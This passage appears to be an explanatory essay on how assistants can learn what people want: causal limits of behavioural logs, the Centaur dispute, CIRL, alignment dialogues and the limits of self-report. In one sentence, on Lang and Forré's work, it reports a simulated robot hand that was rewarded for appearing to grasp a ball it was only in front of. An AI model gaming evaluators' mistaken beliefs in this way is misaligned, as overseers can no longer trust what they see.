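The causal hierarchy theorem applies to a world modelled as a set of mechanisms, each of which fixes one variable from its causes and some outside influences. For almost every such set, complete answers at one layer of the hierarchy leave questions at the next layer open. This means that observation alone, however long it continues, can't establish what would happen if somebody intervened, and experiments alone can't establish what would have happened on one particular occasion.

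Nora's log fits two explanations. Her father's illness may cause both the reading and the takeaways, as in the example. But the totals would be the same if he were never ill and reading itself raised the chance of takeaway from 35% to 65%, perhaps because it used up the time for cooking. In that case, blocking the pages would cut the overall rate to 35%. A log of 10,000 nights would let us estimate both percentages more precisely, but it would still fit both explanations.

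Suppose the assistant does run the coin-toss experiment, and Nora orders a takeaway on half the nights whether or not it blocks the pages. Reading may never affect her dinner. Or it may upset her too much to cook on one night in ten, while on another night in ten an article about cholesterol puts her off a takeaway she would have ordered. The experiment measures only the average effect, so the result would be the same in both cases, and it wouldn't show whether reading affected her dinner last Tuesday.

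The theorem applies to data used without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out", and spend much of their chapter on what can be inferred once some causal assumptions are made. If the assistant had a record of her father's illness and could assume that nothing else influenced both habits, it could calculate the 50% from the log without blocking anything. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe the field as needing assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

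This limit is separate from the one Mindermann and Armstrong proved. Christiano's imaginary table lists what Nora would do if somebody blocked the pages, so a modeller who had it would only need to decide which of her choices were mistakes. A modeller with an ordinary log would also need to work out what she would do if the pages were blocked.

### Five thousand facts about each user

A richer log might contain nearly every confounder. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this with 663 advertising experiments run on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. In each, Facebook randomly kept some users from seeing a campaign, so the researchers knew how much the advertising changed what people did. The typical experiment involved about 7.3 million users.

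They then ignored the random control groups and tried to recover the same effects from the logs by comparing users who had seen an advertisement with users who had not. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's estimates of how likely the person was to respond. One method matched users who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, used one model to predict who saw it and another to predict who bought, then measured any link between seeing the advertisement and buying that these predictions did not explain.

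The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which advertising raised an outcome.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better non-experimental method gave a median estimate of advertising's effect nearly five times the experimental one, and matching gave one almost thirteen times as large. Facebook tries to show each advertisement to people who are likely to respond, so those who saw it would have bought more than the others anyway. Even adjusting for 5,000 facts about each person didn't remove that difference.

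Gordon and colleagues think the problem lay in the data more than in the models. Whether someone sees an advertisement depends on an auction held at that moment, and platforms typically don't keep the details. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that had records of individual bids and accurately recovered the experimental result. A log can therefore support causal estimates if it records why each person saw what they did. For Nora, that would mean recording what made her open a medical page on some nights and not others.

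The effects of advertising are hard to measure because they are small and because ads are shown mostly to people who were already likely to buy. An assistant that chooses what to suggest creates the same problem. If it offers Nora a takeaway menu on the evenings when it expects her to want one, she will tend to order after its offers, whether or not the offers had any effect.

Causes missing from the data also distort estimates of what people want. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* describes a hypothetical model that infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may attribute the preference to something that happens to vary with the weather, or it may estimate that people hardly care which drink they get. It can still predict sales well on data like its training data,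 even though its estimate of people's tastes is wrong.

### Guesses and criticism

Karl Popper argued that explanations begin as guesses rather than coming out of the data. A scientist conjectures an explanation, works out what could not happen if it were true, and then tries to show that it is wrong, by argument or experiment. Observation matters mostly for this testing. Popper once opened a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked him what he wanted them to observe, because the instruction hadn't given them anything to look for.

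Whoever designed Nora's log also had to decide what to record. They included web pages and deliveries because software can record them easily. The log has no column for her father because nobody guessed it would need one.

The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, is more demanding about which guesses deserve a test. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he considers the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. An experiment could easily refute it, but Deutsch thinks it is reasonable that nobody has run one, because the theory doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold. Infinitely many theories have the same flaw, and without an explanation there is no more reason to try a kilogram of grass than two kilograms, or a kilogram of clover.

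A detailed log contains many patterns that look like cause and effect but aren't. If it covers 1,000 habits, there are 499,500 pairs to compare. Even if all the habits were unrelated, a statistical test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 5,000 pairs. Stricter tests would remove most of those, but the link between Nora's reading and her takeaways would survive, because it is a real pattern. But there is no good account of how reading about a hip operation makes someone order noodles, and a person who looked for one would start to suspect that something else explained the link.

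Deutsch also imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but can't explain it. Given the design of a spaceship that would explode at take-off, the oracle would predict the explosion. The engineers would still have to guess what was wrong with the design, change it and consult the oracle again. Christiano's table would be an oracle of this kind for Nora. An assistant could look up how she would respond to any offer, but it would first have to think of the offer.

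Medicine is a problem for the stronger version of this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone showed how it works, and a randomised trial can establish that a drug helps even when nobody knows its mechanism. By Woodward's standard, such a trial explains a little, since it shows what would have happened to the patients without the drug. If a randomised trial showed that putting a home-cooked meal in Nora's freezer halved her takeaway orders, that would be worth knowing even if nobody could say why. This is a weaker objection to Popper's point than to Deutsch's, because somebody would still have had to think of the meal before a trial could test it.

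### A model of orbits without gravity

Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law.

They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict each next position. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance:

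F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Finally, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers. They applied it to the model's force predictions for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), and three didn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

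The test is harsh in one respect. The force on a planet depends directly on the planet's mass, but when the star is far heavier, the planet's path hardly depends on it, so a model that predicts only positions would gain little accuracy from learning that mass. This doesn't explain the missing distances, but it suggests that the model could predict so well because it needed to learn only what helped with the next position.

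Models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello gave a similar result. They nearly always predicted legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong yet allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept as much information about the board as it needed to predict legal moves. To predict takeaways, a model of Nora may likewise need only to track something that rises and falls with her father's health, without representing her father.

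Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier project by Lemos and others that did recover the law of gravity from orbits. That team had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so this is another case of inferring causes after assuming some.

### The dispute over Centaur

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In 2024 Marcel Binz and colleagues released Centaur, a large language model further trained to predict human choices, and *Nature* published their paper the following year. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the training data contain over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, which the team rewrote as text. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It could also still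 predict choices when an experiment's cover story was changed, and in some new kinds of task.

Some critics suspect that Centaur predicts well for the wrong reason. In many experiments people repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can do well by continuing the sequence. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that Centaur beat the psychological models even when it wasn't given the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to answer "J" every time. A system that followed this order would have stopped resembling the participants, but Centaur still predicted their choices better than the psychological models in all four tasks. It did significantly better with the original instructions, though, so it wasn't ignoring them.

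*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) provides the best evidence against the pure shortcut theory. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then replaced what participants had seen and the results of their choices with generic placeholders, but kept the sequence of choices. Across 27 experiments, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and performed worse than chance. They must therefore use the content of the task. Even so, Oh and Gobet write that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

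Another complaint is that Centaur lacks human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics found it recalled far more digits and reacted far faster than people do. According to figures quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), tests by Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues showed that it recalled up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and responded in one millisecond.

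*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that these oddities follow from the kind of model Centaur is. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember things better as time passes or to recall long lists more easily than short ones, but Centaur could learn either pattern if the training data contained it. A model that would fit the opposite of human behaviour equally well doesn't explain why people behave as they do. Popper wanted theories to rule things out for a similar reason.

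Other critics say that even flawless predictions would not amount to an explanation. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes this objection but grants that the collection of experiments is a valuable resource. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) compares Centaur to someone who reads the beginning of a story about an experiment and tries to finish it without ever taking part in the experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based on behaviour alone could give the same rating to a system with a mind and a system without one.

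Binz's team can answer some of this. Orr and colleagues note that an early version of the work claimed to offer a unified model of human cognition, and that the published version toned down this claim. The published version presents turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. Binz told BBC Science Focus, in *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, that he hopes such models will later teach researchers something about the human mind.

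The team's best answer is a worked example of using Centaur to find an explanation. Participants in one experiment had chosen between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The explanation the researchers got from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule left some of the pattern in the choices unexplained.

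The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule got wrong. In these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of its two parts, which anyone can read and dispute. The new rule scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, but they revised and scored it on the same experiment, so it still needs a test on new data. This is a sensible use for a model that only predicts, because its predictions can help locate where an explanation fails, even though finding a better explanation still takes guessing and revising.

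### When prediction is enough

An assistant might not need explanations if it only has to anticipate what someone will want. If Nora's assistant just brings up the menu when she opens a medical page, it will be right 65% of the time, even though illness leads her to both. People use barometers to predict the weather in the same way. Much of what assistants do is of this kind, such as loading the next document or suggesting the usual train, and for these jobs a pattern is enough.

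A pattern can mislead the assistant when conditions change or the assistant changes them. Suppose the assistant has learned only that Nora orders on 65% of the nights when she reads and on 35% of other nights.

| Situation | Takeaway rate the model predicts | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Things go on as before | 50% | 50% |
| The assistant blocks the pages | 35% | 50% |
| Her father is well every night | 41% | 25% |
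| Her father is ill every night | 59% | 75% |

The model is exactly right in the situation it was trained on. When her father recovers, it predicts too many orders, because it only registers that she is reading less. It predicts too few when he gets worse, which is when she most needs help.

If each order costs £20, the model predicts that blocking the pages will save Nora £600 over the next 200 nights. Blocking them saves nothing, and on most nights when her father is ill it stops her looking up what is wrong with him. An assistant that acts for someone often creates situations that its log doesn't contain. Nobody had blocked the pages on any of the ordinary nights, so more data from those nights would not have revealed the mistake.

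### Whether better prediction finds the causes

A more capable model might discover the missing cause because doing so would improve its predictions. If her father's illness comes in spells of a week or more, some weeks will have both more reading and more takeaway, and a model could infer a hidden factor from that pattern. Predictions from reading alone are right on 65% of nights, and predictions from the true factor would be right on 75%, so training would reward the discovery. Such a model might even correctly predict that blocking the pages would change nothing. One commenter on Steinhardt's post argues more generally that a sufficiently capable system would keep trying different kinds of model until it found one that fitted.

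This objection is the hardest to answer, and it is partly right. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent which performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Steinhardt proposes a similar standard, that a model should predict well in many situations that could have occurred, including ones where somebody intervenes. But both the proof and the standard concern performance when conditions change. Training a model to be accurate on one unchanging log doesn't push it towards a causal model in the same way, and the orbit model had almost no errors left to learn from.

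A pattern can also be very stable without being causal. Another commenter on the same post gives the example of siblings' eye colours, which match more often than chance in every generation, but giving one sister coloured contact lenses doesn't change the other's eye colour.

Oh and Gobet tested 14 models trained on human choices. On experiments in the training collection, all 14 beat the best model without that training, but only three did on 18 experiments from outside the collection. Larger models did better on the new experiments, so scale helps a model cope with change, although in this study it was far from enough.

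Even if a model finds the hidden factor, the factor is unlabelled. It could be a sick parent, a stressful project at work or Nora's own back pain, and the assistant should do something different in each case.

### Reasons in diaries and messages

Real logs contain messages as well as page visits and deliveries. The assistant would learn more about Nora's takeaways from one text to her sister, "Dad's bad again, can't face cooking", than from another 200 nights of the same two entries. The text includes both the missing cause and her reason. An assistant that reads messages has a large advantage over one that only counts events, because people put what they know about causes into what they write.

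Messages do not always show why someone acted. People leave out what the other person already knows. If Nora's sister also visits their father, Nora might write to her only "same as yesterday, you?" She might tell her manager that she is tired and tell a friend that she is trying every noodle bar in town, and both could be true without either being why she ordered. Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it applies here, since a message may show only that she had the reason. People can also be wrong about their own reasons.

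A model trained only to predict could learn that the words "can't face cooking" in a message tend to come twenty minutes before an order, and use them just as it uses the medical pages. To use the message as an explanation, the model would have to infer things beyond that pattern, such as that a bowl of soup from a neighbour would help and that blocking the pages would not.

### Explanations from language models

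A language model could do that, and it could also propose explanations that nobody had written down. If shown 100 nights of medical pages, today's models would probably suggest within seconds that someone close to Nora is ill. On Popper and Deutsch's view, we should judge a guess by how well it stands up to criticism, whether a person or a machine made it. DeepSeek-R1's rule about expert ratings, for example, turned out to be a useful guess that needed correcting.

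A language model will usually produce several guesses, though, and all of them will sound plausible. Nora may have a sick parent, be ill herself, be training as a nurse or worry a great deal about her health. Shaikh and colleagues' program produced a plausible story about food deliveries and convenience, and nothing in the inbox could have contradicted it. If the system accepts the most fluent story, it adds an explanation to the log without testing it.

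The log can rule out some guesses. A student nurse would probably read less outside term time, and someone who was ill herself would probably have prescriptions and appointments. A sick father and a habit of worrying are harder to separate, because both predict reading late at night and having no energy to cook. But they predict different results if the assistant blocked the pages. Someone who worries about every symptom might sleep better, while Nora, whose father is sick, would ring the hospital at midnight to ask what the doctor had meant.

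## Asking the person and testing the model's guesses

Nora's assistant can find out whether someone close to her is ill by asking her, without blocking any web pages. Asking works less well when people haven't worked out the answer themselves, for example why they pay for a gym they never visit. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier found that many members on monthly contracts would have spent less by paying per visit. They think this is mainly because people overestimate how often they will go, but any one member may have a different reason.

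### A gym membership that goes unused

Iris, an invented person, pays £40 a month for a gym. Her log shows the payments, a few searches for beginners' weights routines and no visits for ten weeks. To find out what is going on, an assistant could take these steps:

1. It lists rival accounts that fit the log. Iris may want to go but keep putting it off, she may have lost interest and not got round to cancelling, or she may dislike training in a crowd.
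2. It gives each account a probability.
3. It works out how Iris would answer various questions if each account were true, and looks for a question on which the accounts disagree.
4. It asks her that question.
5. It updates the probabilities and repeats the process until it is sure enough for whatever it is thinking of doing.

"If you could cancel tonight with one tap, would you?" is a much better question for Iris than "Is exercise important to you?", which would be useless because she would probably say yes whichever account was true. Suppose she says she wouldn't cancel (all figures are invented).

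| Account | Probability before | Chance she would say yes | Probability after she says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps putting it off | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| She has lost interest | 40% | 90% | 8% |
| She dislikes the crowd | 20% | 40% | 25% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The assistant multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a "no", which gives 0.32, 0.04 and 0.12, then divides each product by their total, 0.48.

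A small experiment can help distinguish the remaining explanations. With Iris's agreement, the assistant picks five of the next ten weeks at random, books her a session in each, and reminds her the night before to pack her bag. If she has been putting off going, the assistant predicts a 60% chance that she goes in each booked week and a 10% chance in each of the others. Under the other two explanations, it predicts a 10% chance every week, booked or not. Iris goes in three of the booked weeks and none of the others, which raises the probability that she was putting it off to about 99%.

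That figure depends heavily on the assumed 60% and 10%. A simpler check doesn't use them. If the bookings made no difference, the chance of all three visits falling in booked weeks would be 1 in 12, or about 8%. Someone who doubted the assistant's assumptions could reasonably want another ten weeks.

Updating also only moves probability between the explanations on the list, and the true one may be missing. For example, Iris may have hurt her shoulder in March and be waiting for it to heal. The assistant should therefore begin with an open question, such as "What has kept you away?", so that she can give an explanation it hadn't guessed.

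### When a question is worth the interruption

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) formalises this as a game in which a person and a machine receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants. The person knows this, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possibility. Learning what the person wants helps the machine earn more reward, so it has an incentive to watch the person and, if its available actions include asking, to ask.

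Suppose cancelling the membership is worth 40 to Iris if she has lost interest and −60 if she hasn't, because she would have to pay to rejoin. Leaving it alone is worth 0. A question costs her 2 in annoyance, and she answers it correctly (invented figures again). If *p* is the probability that she has lost interest, then

value of cancelling now = 40*p* − 60(1 − *p*)

value of asking first = 40*p* − 2

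When *p* is 0.4, cancelling now is worth −20 and asking first is worth 14. Asking is the best option whenever *p* is between 5% and about 97%. Above that, the assistant cancels without asking. This is sensible if its probabilities are right, but an assistant that is wrongly certain will also stop asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that someone who behaves just as she would if she were alone often doesn't teach a model her preferences in the best way. Iris might help the model more by describing the one class she loved, even if it no longer runs.

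The theory assumes that Iris knows what she wants and that the machine has an accurate model of how her answers depend on it. The second assumption is normative, and no amount of behavioural data can supply it. The machine also needs an accurate model of what she thinks she is judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system with an accurate model of what they believed could have learned that they liked grasping.

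In Lang and Forré's model, how strongly a person believes each feature is present is multiplied by how much she likes it, and her rating is the sum of the results. Suppose Iris believes every session the assistant suggests is both crowded and late. Her ratings then show only how much she dislikes the two together. To separate them, the assistant would have to suggest a session she knew was late but not crowded. The work is theoretical, and its proposal for using language models to represent people's beliefs is preliminary.

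### Choosing questions instead of collecting more days

Gwern expects a few well-chosen questions to reveal more than a long passive log, in which informative choices are rare. Suppose the most Iris would pay for a gym she actually used is between £0 and £64 a month. Asking whether she would pay £32 halves that range, and each further question can halve it again, so six answers can find her limit to within £1. Ten years of £40 payments would show her response to only one price, which she may not have thought about since she joined.

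Gwern says targeted questions can shrink error exponentially, much faster than random sampling does, though he calls this comparison "hand-wavy" in a note in the essay's source file. The comparison is fair for questions like the one about price, as long as the answers are reliable. If Iris gets the £32 question wrong, the other five answers will narrow down the wrong half of the range, so a real system would need to repeat some questions in different words.

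Most questions about what someone wants don't have a number for an answer. For these, Gwern uses what he calls an interview prompt. A language model reads an essay or interview, generates many questions for its author and writes several possible answers to each. It then chooses the most interesting question. In the transcripts, he finds that the models look for questions whose answers are hard to predict, which resembles the third step in Iris's case. Gwern often needs a break after answering, and he would like a personal model to ask a lot at first and later only a few hard questions a day. He reports no measurements of how much the answers improve a model.

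### Alignment dialogues

In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) developed a way for apps that help people change their habits to ask users what they want. They argue that behavioural data are a poor guide for such apps, because the data describe what users do now and users want to change that. In their example, John tells the app that he doesn't like his exercise schedule. The app asks whether he has lost his motivation. He says he wants more variety, so the app adds swimming.

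Either the person or the app can start such a dialogue, for instance when the app detects a missed session. They first discuss the immediate problem. If that isn't enough, the app asks about the person's values and updates its model of them. Chen and colleagues note that the person's circumstances, mood, health or goals may have changed since the model was last accurate.

The researchers showed sample dialogues to 13 people in two focus groups. One participant objected to the phrase "cheat meal" because it implied wrongdoing, and another thought an offer to balance a meal with a bland diet sounded like a punishment. In her doctoral thesis, *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, lead researcher Chen (2026) concludes from this study that probing for values often triggers negative emotions.

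*Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that compared ways of asking. In it, 234 people named a health goal and some situations where they expected to struggle to keep to it. A chatbot then questioned each person about one of these situations, summarised their reasons and asked them to rate the result.

| How the chatbot asked | Completeness of the reasons (out of 5) | Experience of the dialogue (out of 7) |
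|---|---|---|
| Mainly open "why" questions | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Open questions about other people, circumstances and values | 4.17 | 4.37 |
| The same topics, with answers to pick from | 3.78 | 4.41 |

Specific open questions did well on both measures. In the version that repeated "why", 83% of answers to the first question contained something new, compared with 27% of answers to the fourth. People who got the "why" questions also felt less pride in themselves afterwards, although shame and guilt did not differ clearly between the versions.

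The participants were imagining future lapses, which may be easier to discuss than a gym session they skipped last night. The chatbot also built its summary from their own answers, so a high rating shows that it recorded what they said but is little evidence of whether they gave the real reason.

### Asking again later

People can also change their answers after seeing the consequences. A browser extension from Gebreegziabher and colleagues prompts users to rate a chatbot's answer a second time when a related email turns up. In its trial, participants rated 71 of 182 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in eight.

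One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then heard from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Her first rating honestly reflected how good the answer had seemed, but only her second reflected whether it was useful.

Trust was the only one of the five ratings to change by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.045), but the study had only eight participants, and the change would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five ratings. The method is more promising than the result. The extension keeps the browsing history on the person's own computer, and at the second rating it asks permission to share only the part between the two ratings. Participants found that this record helped them remember what they had checked and why. The researchers do not treat either rating as the correct one.

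Iris's assistant could do the same by asking her on Monday whether she wants a session on Thursday, and on Friday whether she is glad she went or relieved she didn't. If she regularly looks forward to sessions and regrets them afterwards, the assistant would need both answers to detect the problem.

### Experiments on one person

Doctors sometimes use single-person experiments to choose a treatment. They give one patient a drug in some periods and a placebo in others, in random order, and compare how the patient does. The random order guards against confounders. If Iris had chosen her own booked weeks, for example, she might have picked the quiet ones at work.

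These experiments work best when an effect appears and wears off quickly. A month of booked sessions could give Iris a habit that lasted into the unbooked weeks, and the comparison would then understate how much the bookings had helped. An effect can also fade while the experiment is still running. In a study of an app called HeartSteps, Klasnja and colleagues (2019) randomly varied when people's phones suggested a walk. The suggestions increased walking at first, but the effect weakened over the following weeks. This method can't test choices that can't be reversed, such as having a child.

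A successful experiment shows what gets Iris to the gym, but not whether she is better off for going. Dana wanted the benefits of exercise but undervalued the future, while Fay underestimated the effort. A booking might get both of them to go, but only Dana would gain from it. Iris therefore needs to be asked afterwards how the session went, which brings back the problem of how far to trust her answer.

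### Why people give the wrong reasons

People can be wrong about why they did something without noticing. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they mentioned things like the quality of the stockings. Nearly all denied that position had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it might have.

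Critics think this shows less than it seems to. Newell and Shanks (2014) suggest that shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right, keeping each new one if it seemed at least as good as the one before. Position would then have affected the choice only through their judgment of quality, and they would have been right to say they chose by quality. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report their thoughts fairly accurately while having them, but do worse when they have to reconstruct causes afterwards. So an assistant should ask Iris what she is thinking as she decides to stay at home, rather than in a questionnaire three months later.

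Choice blindness is harder to explain away. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

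People have little at stake when choosing between strangers' faces, so the result may exaggerate how easily they lose track of choices they care about. Careful interviewing also makes a large difference. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had decided. In those cases, people detected about 80% of the swaps. This is a good reason to ask Iris to describe last Thursday evening step by step before asking her why she didn't go.

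Questions can also change the preference they are meant to measure. In a later study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014), people who had accepted a swapped face tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Spangenberg (1997) reported that health club members went more often after a researcher phoned to ask whether they expected to use the club. Later reviews found that such questions have a small effect on average. Iris might say she intends to go mainly because it sounds better than admitting she doesn't, and then go on Friday because she said so.

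Iris's answers are still useful, because the experiments mostly concern the causes of quick choices, which people can't easily observe. She is the best source on whether her shoulder hurts, whether she felt stared at last time and whether she is moving house in June, and most of these facts would never appear in her log.

### How well interviews and questionnaires predict

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence for asking people directly. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, because people's answers vary. The models matched people's answers about 69% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time.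 Dividing the first figure by the second gives the headline score of 85%. Models given only a person's demographic details scored 71% on the same scale.

The results of a 2025 mega-study by Peng, Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University seem much less encouraging. The team built digital twins of people who had already answered about 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins predict how people differed from one another, but did little to help them predict a particular person's exact answer.

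The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. A model can score well on accuracy by predicting answers that most people share, while a correlation across people measures only how well it predicts the differences between them. The Columbia team also used new experiments, while Park and colleagues' main test was a survey about attitudes and circumstances, which a two-hour conversation about someone's life is likely to cover.

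In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements of how a person had answered some World Values Survey questions and asked them to predict the person's other answers. With no personal information, GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time. Fifty statements raised this to 60.6%, and 200 raised it to 63.5%, so the first 50 helped more than the next 150. But always choosing the most common answer worldwide scored 65.0%, slightly better than any of the ten models tested.

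The answers contained more information than the models used. A simple program that found the respondents most similar to the person and chose the answer most of them gave was right 73.7% of the time. Newer language models may well close this gap.

All three studies use what people say to predict what they will say next, and none compares an interview with a behavioural log. To do that, a researcher would have to build two models of the same person, one from a two-hour interview and one from a year of records, and score both on choices the person made later. The scoring should include whether the person was still content with each choice after a few weeks, because a log has an obvious advantage in predicting behaviour and an interview has one in predicting answers.

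### Showing people what the model has inferred

An assistant can also show its guesses to the person and invite corrections. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) adapted Shaikh and colleagues' general user model to read people's ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users explored the model's inferences about them and rated 215 in total. Each participant picked half of the inferences they rated, and the system picked the other half, choosing those it ranked as most sensitive.

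Most people were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. People seemed to mind especially when they couldn't see how the system had produced an inference.

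Fifteen inferences made participants uncomfortable even though they were accurate, including one about a participant's gender identity. Another 22 were uncomfortable and wrong. In one case, the system mistook a detail in a job advertisement that a participant had pasted in for a fact about that participant. In another, it treated a single request as a habit. Participants wanted to correct errors like these, and some wanted to limit who could use accurate inferences. Average comfort was 3.75 for use by the AI company itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services acting on the person's behalf.

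Monteiro and colleagues did not test whether corrections improved the system's model. In an older experiment, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) let people view and edit their interest profiles, which were lists of keywords that a news service used to choose articles for them. People liked having the control, but their edits could make the recommendations worse. Deleting a keyword could remove useful information along with the mistake. A language model could use a correction such as "I was only asking for my sister" to reinterpret one conversation and leave the rest of the profile unchanged.

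Corrections can also be inaccurate. If the assistant tells Iris that she avoids the gym because she feels self-conscious, she may delete the statement because it is false or because it embarrasses her. The assistant doesn't have to decide which. It can stop using the statement, as she asked, and still suggest quieter times to go.

### When the log and the person disagree

Suppose Iris says that she goes to the gym "most weeks", but the entry records show three visits in ten weeks. We should trust the records on this question, because software counts people's routine behaviour better than they do. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies that compared people's reports of their phone and other media use with logs of that use, and found only moderate agreement.

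It is harder to decide whether to rely on Iris's word or the log when the disagreement is about what she wants. She says she wants to keep the membership and start going properly. One reason to favour the log is that she said the same thing the last two Januaries, and saying it takes no effort, unlike going.

Chen and colleagues disagree, and treat the user as the ultimate source on her own needs. People use a support app because they want to behave differently, so it would be perverse to treat their past behaviour as proof that they don't. Iris can also explain things that the log can't be used to explain, such as the shoulder.

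The strongest reason for giving Iris the last word is that her mistakes are easier to correct than the assistant's. If she overrules the assistant when it is right, she wastes £40 a month and can change her mind whenever she likes. But if the assistant can overrule her, it can explain away her objections when it is wrong, and she has no way to correct it. This argument is weaker if the assistant talked her into her answer, or if she answered in a state she would later disown. When a decision is hard to reverse, it makes sense to ask her again on another day and act only if she gives the same answer.

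Iris has the last word, but the assistant can still tell her things she may not want to hear. It can tell her that her three gym visits cost about £30 each, that all of them came in weeks when it had booked a session, and that she said afterwards she was glad she had gone. Then it can ask whether she would like more bookings, a cheaper gym or no gym at all. If she says she would rather leave things as they are, it should not raise the subject again until the membership is due for renewal.
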